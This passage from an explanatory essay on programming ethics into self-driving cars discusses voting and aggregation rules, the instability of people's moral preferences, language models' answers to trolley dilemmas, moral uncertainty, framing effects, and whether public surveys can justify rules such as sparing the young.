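The theorem doesn't rule out a sensible rule for a car. It applies only when there are three or more options, and majority rule works well when there are two. Even with more options, people's actual rankings may cause no trouble. For instance, the circle couldn't have arisen if none of the three people had ranked staying in lane last. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use the strength of people's preferences, such as averaging scores, but these require some way of comparing one person's scores with another's.

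A programmer who wants to combine rankings of any kind over three or more options does have to give up one of Arrow's conditions. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a person's ranking, gives up the second. Noothigattu and colleagues have an example with five options, here A to E. Half of the voters rank them A, B, C, D, E and the other half D, E, A, B, C. With four points for first place, three for second and so on, one voter from each half gives:

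| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five options | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| After removing B and C | 2 | – | – | 3 | 1 |

A wins at first, but D wins once B and C are removed, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and D. A car that used the Borda count could therefore change its choice when other manoeuvres become unavailable, much as with Henning's rule for rescues.

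The averaged system doesn't have this flaw, because an option's score stays the same whatever the alternatives are. That consistency helps in software that will handle millions of different situations, but it depends on averaging, which can go against the majority's preference, as it did with Anna, Ben and Clara.

Combining answers from the public also gives people a reason to manipulate the result. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the voting approach to other rules and leaves open how to prevent people from lying about their preferences or voting more than once. Participants who answer out of curiosity have little reason to do either, but that might change if they knew a manufacturer would build the answers into its cars.

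### Asking the same person again

All these methods assume that a person's answers reveal a view she will still hold tomorrow. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

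On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, individual participants gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On the three most disputed pairs in the second study, participants gave their own more common answer only 86% to 88% of the time. Because random answering would produce a figure not far above 50%, this is considerable wavering. Only five of the 52 participants answered every repeated pair consistently. Answers to the disputed pairs in the first study were somewhat more stable, at 90% to 95%.

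People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency. They also changed their answers more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. The logistic formula predicts this pattern, so some instability is compatible with a fixed set of weights.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' choices over every possible pair of patients. The figures are for the second study and the logistic model:

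| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| The same person in different sessions | 82.7% |
| Different people | 77.7% |
| An imaginary participant who always follows one fixed rule | 89.3% |

Two models of the imaginary participant differ on one pair in nine, only because each is based on a limited number of answers. Real people disagreed with themselves more often than that, and only slightly less often than they disagreed with one another. The gap between the first two rows understates how much people differ, because the models of different people used all of their sessions, which made them more accurate.

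If people's answers change at random, the changes should largely cancel out in a big survey. Boerstler and colleagues didn't study whether the combined result is stable. But random changes also make a person's answers harder to predict, which makes her weights smaller. Averaging the weights therefore gives less influence to people who waver, even if they waver because they see the force of both sides.

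Some of the changes may not be random. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), another study of kidney allocation, reports that some participants changed how they decided over time, sometimes by considering fewer factors. When a person's answers and decision-making were both unstable, a model trained on their early answers became less accurate over time. A programmer would have to decide whether people adopted a simpler method because they had thought the question through or because they were bored.

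Asking more questions might help to tell the difference, and researchers can save time by choosing each question based on earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) finds in simulations that this makes learning more efficient when answers are slightly noisy, but can make it less efficient when preferences are very unstable. Early answers that don't reflect a settled view can lead the software to ask the wrong questions later.

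### Rules learned from text

A large language model also contains a kind of rule for dilemmas. It learns from an enormous amount of text, and developers then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. A programmer can describe a dilemma in words and ask what the car should do, without choosing a list of features in advance. However, the model has no separate weight for each feature that the programmer could inspect.

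*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compares the answers of 19 language models, in more than 100 languages, with some 40 million human answers from the Moral Machine. Most of the models didn't match human preferences closely. The match was about as good in languages with little available text as in widely used ones. These results are for 2024 models, and later ones may answer differently.

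Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models showed a stronger omission bias than human participants in moral dilemmas. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the question changed from whether to act to whether to refrain. Comparing models before and after additional training suggested that this training was the likely cause. A car that relied on such a model might stay in its lane more often than the public wants, or change its behaviour because an engineer rephrased the instruction.

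Matching the Moral Machine more closely wouldn't necessarily make a language model a better guide. The Moral Machine's participants had to choose whom to spare, so a model that reproduced their answers perfectly would favor executives over homeless people, a preference most people reject when the question allows them to. Moore and colleagues provide a better test in one respect, because their participants judged how to reconcile competing interests. They also found important differences between people and language models.

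### Weighing theories instead of people

A programmer could also combine moral theories rather than people's answers. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask what someone should do if she finds several theories plausible but isn't sure which is right. One proposal is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*:

expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum over theories of (credence in the theory × how strongly the theory favours the option).

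A *credence* is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose a programmer has a credence of 0.9 in a theory that counts only deaths, and 0.1 in a theory that forbids killing someone by swerving. The first favours swerving by one unit for every life saved overall. The second opposes it by 20 units. With one person at the side and *n* people ahead, the car should swerve only if

0.9 × (*n* − 1) > 0.1 × 20,

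which requires at least four people ahead. A ban in which the programmer has little confidence thus works much like the extra weight on deaths caused by swerving.

The mathematics and the main difficulty are the same as in averaging people's scores. Neither theory implies that breaking the ban is as bad as 20 deaths. If the figure were 200, the car would swerve only if at least 24 people were ahead. If killing is infinitely bad under the theory with the ban, the car could never swerve as long as the programmer had any credence in that theory above zero. Moore and colleagues use the term *fanaticism* for the tendency of strong minority views to dominate such sums.

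Some philosophers prefer methods based on agreement. They cite a proposal by Newberry and Ord that treats moral theories as parties that must reach a settlement, and they note that multiplying the theories' scores would capture many of its advantages. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that multiplying is too conservative and defend adding the scores instead.

Expected choiceworthiness has one clear advantage over a survey. If someone finds a flaw in the argument for a moral theory, the programmer can lower her credence in that theory, whereas the average of a million survey answers stays the same. She could use the survey as evidence when setting her credences, but if 70% of participants want a car to stay in its lane, she needn't be 70% confident that staying is right. How much their answers should change her confidence depends on whether she has reason to think that people are good judges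 of such cases.

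## From what people judge to what a machine ought to do

A programmer who becomes more confident in a moral theory after reading a survey is using the answers as evidence. One who fits a formula to the answers and installs it in a car goes further. She relies on the last premise of the derivation, which is that a machine ought to do what such a rule says. Suppose the other premises are true, so that people have a stable view of what a machine may do and software can follow it exactly. What remains of the argument is:

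1. Most people judge that a car ought to spare the larger group.
2. So a car ought to spare the larger group.

It doesn't follow that a machine ought to do what most people judge right, because most people can be wrong. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that beliefs in the superiority of white people and the subordination of women were once widespread, and in some cases almost universal. A survey at the time might have found clear and stable support for such beliefs, and a machine that followed them would have done wrong.

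Inferring what a machine ought to do from what people judge is what philosophers call the *is-ought fallacy*. In the eighteenth century, David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. LaCroix finds this inference common in machine ethics. A bigger sample doesn't help, because even a survey of everyone would only show what people think.

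To repair the argument, its defenders need a *bridging claim*, a premise that connects people's judgments with what a machine ought to do. They could argue that common judgments are evidence of what is right, that people at risk are entitled to a say, or that judgments can guide action once people have checked them against moral theories.

### Common judgment as evidence

With the first of these claims added, the argument becomes:

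1. Most people judge that a car ought to spare the larger group.
2. People usually judge such cases correctly.
3. So a car probably ought to spare the larger group.

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows how strong a majority's judgment could be as evidence. If 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. The theorem therefore supports trusting the majority only when there is already reason to think that individuals are more likely to be right than wrong.

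Savulescu and colleagues argue that moral theories themselves rest on intuitions, often those of a handful of philosophers, so it would be odd to exclude everyone else's unless they were uniquely untrustworthy. They say an intuition can support a moral view as long as nobody has traced it to prejudice or bias, and that it has more support if people in different cultures share it. Allard and Cova, in *What experiments can teach us about justice and impartiality*, add that ordinary people get plenty of practice with moral and political questions, unlike philosophers' puzzles about the nature of knowledge.

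The philosopher Peter Singer, by contrast, thinks our intuitive moral judgments probably come from discarded religions, warped attitudes to sex, and customs that once helped groups survive. He suggests that we might do best to forget those judgments. If he is right, wide agreement proves little, because people with the same history will make the same mistakes, and Condorcet's result doesn't apply to shared errors.

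### Order and framing

Experiments can test part of the second premise without settling which moral judgments are true. If a person gives opposite answers to the same question, one answer must be wrong. A *framing effect* occurs when a morally irrelevant difference in presentation, such as the wording or order of the cases, changes people's judgments. In a 1996 experiment by Petrinovich and O'Neill, people were more willing to divert the trolley when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the one, although both versions described the same deaths.

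The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable, so we shouldn't trust them without independent support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that this depends on how often framing changes someone's answer. She proposes to estimate this from the difference between two groups:

chance that framing determines an answer = share who agree under one framing − share who agree under the other.

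Haidt and Baron told participants about Nick, who lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. In one version they are strangers, and in another they are friends. The lie was rated as worse between friends by 88% of participants who read the strangers version first and 66% of those who read the friends version first. Demaree-Cotton concludes that there was a 22% chance that the order determined a participant's answer. After reviewing other studies in the same way, she finds it unclear whether framing effects are strong enough to support Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion.

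However, the difference between two groups gives only the smallest share of people who could have changed their answers. Some may have changed in the opposite direction and cancelled out others:

| | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Would call the lie worse between friends only if the strangers come first | 22% | 34% |
| Would call it worse only if the friends come first | 0% | 12% |
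| Would change their answer with the order | 22% | 46% |

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that showing each framing to different people isn't enough to accurately measure how common framing effects are. Researchers also have to test the same people under both framings.

Even 46% would be less damaging than it sounds, because someone whose answer depends on the order is still right in one of the two orders. If both orders are equally common, the order causes errors in between 11% and 23% of answers. That is below 45%, Sinnott-Armstrong's example of a chance of error too high for a justified belief. But the calculation leaves out people who are wrong in both orders, so it would miss errors caused by a prejudice that the order doesn't affect.

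The size of the effect matters most for a machine where opinion is divided. A clear majority condemned Nick's lie more strongly when it was between friends, whichever version came first, but a shift of 22 points could easily reverse the majority on a question such as whether to spare the young. Framing can also make a judgment stronger or weaker without reversing it, which would alter the weights in a formula fitted to ratings.

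Asking philosophers instead of the public doesn't avoid the problem. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman looked for a level of philosophical expertise that reduces the influence of order and framing on moral judgment, and reported in 2015 that they had not yet found evidence of one, according to a 2024 chapter by Paulo and colleagues.

### Greene's argument about irrelevant features

Some features that influence people belong to the case itself. Joshua Greene, whose team put people in a brain scanner in 2001, argues that the reluctance to push a man off a footbridge depends partly on a feature that shouldn't matter. In outline:

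1. People judge a killing more harshly when the killer uses physical force directly on the victim.
2. It makes no moral difference whether the killer pushes the man or drops him through a trapdoor by remote control.
3. So the additional reluctance to push him is no reason to think that pushing is worse.

The first premise fits the finding by Cushman and colleagues that people judge harm more severely when it involves physical contact. The second is a moral claim that no experiment could establish. The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the conclusion therefore rests mainly on this second premise, and the psychology adds little. Greene accepts that his argument needs a moral premise but thinks this one is far less controversial than the conclusion. That seems fair, since few people would argue that pushing is worse *because* it involves hands. They could still object to using the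 man's body to stop the trolley, which also happens if he falls through the trapdoor.

Greene's second argument is more relevant to self-driving cars. He compares gut reactions to the automatic settings on a camera, which work well in the conditions they were made for. Evolution, culture and personal experience have shaped our reactions to one person shoving another, but we have no comparable experience of programming a fleet of cars. Greene therefore recommends slower reasoning for unfamiliar problems. Allard and Cova mention the contrary suggestion that cultural evolution has gradually improved common sense about morality and politics. That may be true of sharing food or keeping promises, but self-driving cars are too new for this process to have corrected many mistakes about them.

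A car that swerves doesn't push anyone, so the argument about physical force doesn't apply to most judgments about swerving. A researcher could extend Greene's method to other influences, such as whether a vignette mentions the engineers, but the second premise would then be harder to defend. Some people will think it irrelevant who wrote the program, while others will think a good judge should consider the engineers' responsibility.

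### Dilemmas as tests of machines

Researchers who use survey answers to benchmark a program's ethics need known correct answers, not just a general trust in common judgment. A collection of labelled photographs can test image-recognition software because somebody knows which pictures show apples. LaCroix argues that moral dilemmas can't play this role because they are designed to have no clear solution. On this account, comparing cases as Foot did can show only that if your intuitions follow a certain pattern, a certain principle explains them. LaCroix considers it a category mistake to score a machine by the same cases.

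Some of the cases have widely accepted answers, so this objection goes too far. Nearly everyone agrees that Foot's judge must not frame an innocent man, so it would be reasonable to fail a program that framed him. LaCroix also accepts that dilemmas could test machines if we already knew which moral theory was correct. The objection is strongest for the cases that divide people, which are also the cases where a programmer most needs help.

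Someone who believes there are no moral facts can also reply that if nothing makes a decision right apart from people's attitudes, public acceptability is the closest thing to a right answer. On this view, the surveys measure it directly. LaCroix concedes this, but objects that many researchers present a fact about society as though it were a fact about ethics. A manufacturer could then advertise a car as ethical because its decisions match the average participant's judgments.

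The claim that common judgments are evidence does not by itself support a single rule or a set of limits on rules. Agreement can come from insight or from shared prejudice, and the experiments don't show which. People need moral arguments to tell the two apart, and then they are no longer relying on agreement alone.

### A say for the people at risk

The democratic argument doesn't require the majority to be right:

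1. People whom a machine puts at risk should have a say in the rules it follows.
2. The experiments give them that say.
3. So a machine ought to follow the rule that the experiments support.

The first premise is attractive because pedestrians can't avoid self-driving cars by refusing to buy one. Savulescu and colleagues argue that in a liberal democracy a policy is legitimate only if the public helps shape it. They also count public support as a reason for a policy, though other reasons can outweigh it. Allard and Cova argue, more practically, that even a true theory of justice would have little chance of success if its arguments started from premises that ordinary citizens found implausible.

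The British philosopher John Harris dismissed the Moral Machine as "useless" in 2020. He compares polling people about ethics to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which shape they would prefer. He thinks that public morality develops slowly, through history, literature and experience, and that a few seconds of clicking can't capture it. Paulo and colleagues reply in their chapter that majorities can be wrong, but so can individual philosophers. They argue that giving the majority's judgment no weight would result in a tyranny of the moral few.

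Harris also appeals to the law. In 1884 an English court heard the case of two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten their cabin boy to survive, and rejected their defence that the killing was necessary. More than a century later, English judges allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die, but only after a long and careful legal process. Harris concludes that a mature democracy doesn't settle such questions in advance with an online game. Paulo and colleagues reply that legislators can change the law and may consider what the public wants when they do. They add that the sailors faced a single emergency, whereas a regulator writes a general rule for accidents that will keep happening.

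This is a good reply to the claim that surveys are useless, but it leaves the second premise in doubt. If the legislature decides, the survey results are only advice. Jean-François Bonnefon, a co-author of the Moral Machine, seems to want no more than that. His complaint about the German ethics commission was that citizens couldn't voice their preferences even when the specialists disagreed.

### When the majority wants to discriminate

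A majority can vote for rules that favour itself at other people's expense. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population that is 70% elderly and votes to spare the elderly rather than the young. The Moral Machine didn't ask whether cars should favour compatriots or members of one's own ethnic group. In smaller trolley experiments, according to Savulescu and colleagues, many people put compatriots first and some discriminated by race. Savulescu and colleagues think policymakers should ignore a preference for one's own ethnic group, however strong it is.

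A defender of the democratic argument can accept this. In a constitutional democracy, fundamental rights limit what the majority may enact, and Paulo and colleagues accept the same limit for rules about cars. But the limit has to come from outside the experiments. They can't establish which of the majority's preferences are discriminatory, because the same majority answers every question.

Letting owners program their own cars would avoid a vote, but Savulescu and colleagues expect that people would program their cars to save themselves and their families. The earlier finding that people prefer to buy a car that protects its occupants supports this. Pedestrians would also have no say in how the cars are programmed.

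Saving the larger group looks like the best candidate for a rule with broad support, but the figures are in dispute. In their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair suggest that this preference may be their most important finding. They report that 81.6% of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study still wanted to save more people when they could choose equal treatment. In his review of the book, titled *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) says they may have reversed the numbers. On his reading of the supplementary data, 81.6% chose equal treatment and only 17.9% wanted to save more people.

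If Hölzer is right, a central piece of evidence for the rule counts against it. His reading would be surprising, because it implies that the second study's wording made people much more willing to ignore numbers, even though it made them less willing than before to ignore age. Still, a regulator should check the original data before citing either figure.

### Who designs the vote

Even when a majority is fair-minded, someone has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to measure their views, and which procedure turns many views into one decision. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that these decisions are moral ones. They conclude that combining people's preferences doesn't avoid moral theory, as researchers sometimes hope, but only moves the moral choice to another place, where it may be harder to see.

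They divide a machine's decision into three stages. It first evaluates the options by their morally relevant features, then works out which options are permissible, and finally selects one of those. In the notation used earlier, the second stage produces *P(A)* and the third *d(A)*. Their example is software that decides whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Three features matter:

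| Feature | Removing the post | Leaving it up |
|---|---|---|
| It shows a naked child | For | Against |
| It is in the public domain | Neutral | For |
| It is historically important | Against | For |

If an option is permissible only when at least two features favour it, the software must leave the post up. If one feature against an option is enough to rule it out, neither option is permissible. Both rules use the same judgments about the features, so those judgments can't determine which rule to use. The designers could ask the public to choose between the rules, but they would then need a rule for combining the answers.

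Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, find a related weakness in referendums, which often produce only a coarse result and lose the reasoning behind people's votes. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov go further in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). As their research group MINT (2025) summarizes the paper, they examine three ways to give AI systems acceptable values:

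- *Crowdsourcing* collects moral judgments from many people, as the Moral Machine did.
- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* trains a system toward answers that people rate highly.
- *Constitutional AI* trains it to follow a written list of principles.

Schuster and Kilov argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to think a controversial answer is correct, or enough political legitimacy to impose it. The dispute about age illustrates both problems. Someone who thinks a car should ignore age learns from the Moral Machine that many visitors disagree, but not why they might be right. She also hasn't taken part in a vote whose result she agreed to accept.

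A parliament is in a better position because citizens already accept its voting procedure for many other questions on which they disagree, even though someone had to choose that procedure too. The democratic claim can therefore support a single rule, because a legislature can choose one of several permissible rules and make it binding, as it does when it decides which side of the road people drive on. The rule's authority then comes from the legislature, and experiments can only inform its choice. This holds even when a survey would have revealed a voting cycle, since a law stays in force until someone repeals it.

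Regulators have already adopted a fairly specific rule for some emergencies. Hölzer describes United Nations Regulation 157, which applies to automated lane-keeping systems and is binding in the European Union. It lets a car swerve only if all three of these conditions hold:

- Swerving is at least as safe as braking for the car's occupants and other road users.
- The car won't hit another vehicle or road user in its predicted path.
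- The manoeuvre won't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably.

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but writes in a personal capacity, argues that braking should be the default until cars can reliably estimate the consequences of swerving. The regulation gives an answer to most of the dilemmas in the experiments, but not always an attractive one. In the case of the mother and her child, it would apparently forbid swerving because the car would then hit one of them, even though both die if the car stays on course.

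### Checking judgments against theories

Under the third bridging claim, common judgments have a more modest role. In 1951 John Rawls outlined a procedure for ethics that philosophers later developed into a method called *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. If a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises one or the other, and continues until her principles and judgments fit together.

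Allard and Cova explain that Rawls distinguished two versions of reflective equilibrium. In a *narrow* equilibrium, the philosopher finds the principles behind the judgments people already make, much as the statistical models in the previous section estimate weights. In a *wide* equilibrium, people also consider rival views and the arguments for them, and may change their minds. Fitting a model to survey answers does not produce a wide equilibrium.

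Savulescu and colleagues adapt the method to public policy and call the result *collective reflective equilibrium in practice*, or CREP. Its main steps are:

1. Collect data on what the public thinks.
2. Set aside judgments that come from prejudice or bias. Savulescu and colleagues call what remains "laundered" preferences.
3. Select the moral theories and principles to consider. They prefer theories that have survived decades of criticism, but also want to take account of widely shared public values.
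4. Look for the policy that fits best with both the remaining judgments and the theories.
5. Give public attitudes more weight where the theories reasonably disagree, and less where they agree.

The procedure avoids the is-ought fallacy because moral principles enter at the third step. It also explains why policymakers may use some public preferences and ignore others. For example, a wish to favour one's own ethnic group fails at the second step, and no serious theory would support it at the fourth.

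But the procedure doesn't specify how to balance public opinion against theory. Hölzer finds that in Paulo and Kirchmair's version, support for a policy grows with the number of public preferences and theories it matches, whereas in a true equilibrium people would revise each in light of the other. The difference matters when preferences and theories conflict, as in an experiment by Norman Frohlich and colleagues that Allard and Cova describe. Groups chose how to divide earnings without knowing which share each member would receive. Rawls had predicted that people in this position would make the worst-off as well off as possible. None of the 29 groups chose that principle, and 25 chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

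Someone following Rawls's method could revise his principle to fit this result, or keep the principle and object that the participants were unlike the people in his thought experiment, who are extremely cautious and don't yet have views about justice. The same question arises for Geisslinger's planner, which includes a term for the greatest possible harm. Two committees could follow all five steps carefully and still disagree about the answer.

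### Whether to spare the young

The preference for sparing the young is a hard test for CREP because it is neither clearly a prejudice nor clearly backed by a settled principle. The data are already mixed at the first step. Participants in the Moral Machine strongly favoured sparing the young, but opinion is divided when people can choose an impartial option.

The second step is to check whether the preference is biased. Young people might favour the young out of self-interest. In a study by Huang and colleagues about scarce resources in the Covid-19 pandemic, which Allard and Cova summarize, older participants were less willing to give younger patients priority. The gap between the age groups shrank considerably when participants first considered the problem without knowing who they would be, notably because older people became more willing to prioritize the young. This suggests that self-interest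 doesn't explain the preference for the young, and may even have hidden some support for it.

Researchers can also make participants impartial by asking them to imagine being a well-informed spectator who cares equally about everyone. In a comparison by Aguiar and colleagues, people who imagined this made more egalitarian decisions on average than people who decided without knowing their own place. So a researcher who wants impartial preferences about age has to choose between two methods that might give different results.

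Moral theories also differ on whether to favour the young. According to Paulo and Kirchmair, a utilitarian would favour them because they have more years ahead of them, while a follower of Kant would refuse to distinguish between people by their personal features. *Collective reflective equilibrium, algorithmic bioethics and complex ethics* credits Harris with the idea of "fair innings", which holds that resources should go toward giving everyone a reasonable span of life, perhaps 70 or 80 years. This favours a child over someone of 85, but gives no obvious reason to choose a person of 20 over one of 40. But Harris also argued that each of us wants the best chance of the longest and best life we can have, and that justice requires treating these claims equally.

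Because the theories disagree, the fifth step gives public attitudes more weight, but these are divided too. Paulo and Kirchmair therefore propose human rights as a tie-breaker, arguing that these rights reflect a long-established international agreement on fundamental values. They note that most jurisdictions prohibit age discrimination and conclude that the car should ignore age, in agreement with the German rule.

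Hölzer doubts that human rights add an independent moral reason, since the Kantian objection to distinguishing by age already supports the same conclusion. The tie-breaker also assumes what is in dispute. Laws against age discrimination commonly allow different treatment for a good enough reason, and supporters of the fair innings argument believe they have one.

CREP gives a clearer answer about sex and social status. Large majorities want cars to ignore both when given that option, and the principle that people have equal standing supports this preference, although a utilitarian might still make an exception for a doctor in an epidemic. The reflective claim therefore excludes rules that favour men or executives, but it leaves a programmer with several that ignore sex and status, such as staying in the lane, choosing at random or saving the larger group. Hölzer makes a similar point about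 the human-rights tie-breaker, which may rule out unacceptable policies without selecting among the rest.

Hölzer would add a technical test to the second step and set aside answers to questions that no car could face. Current systems can't reliably detect age, sex or status, and sometimes can't count the people in front of them. They may still treat people unequally by accident. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller than adults, so a car whose program ignores age could put children at greater risk. Engineers can reduce this difference by labelling children in the training data, so the software may have to learn to recognise children to protect them as well as it protects adults.
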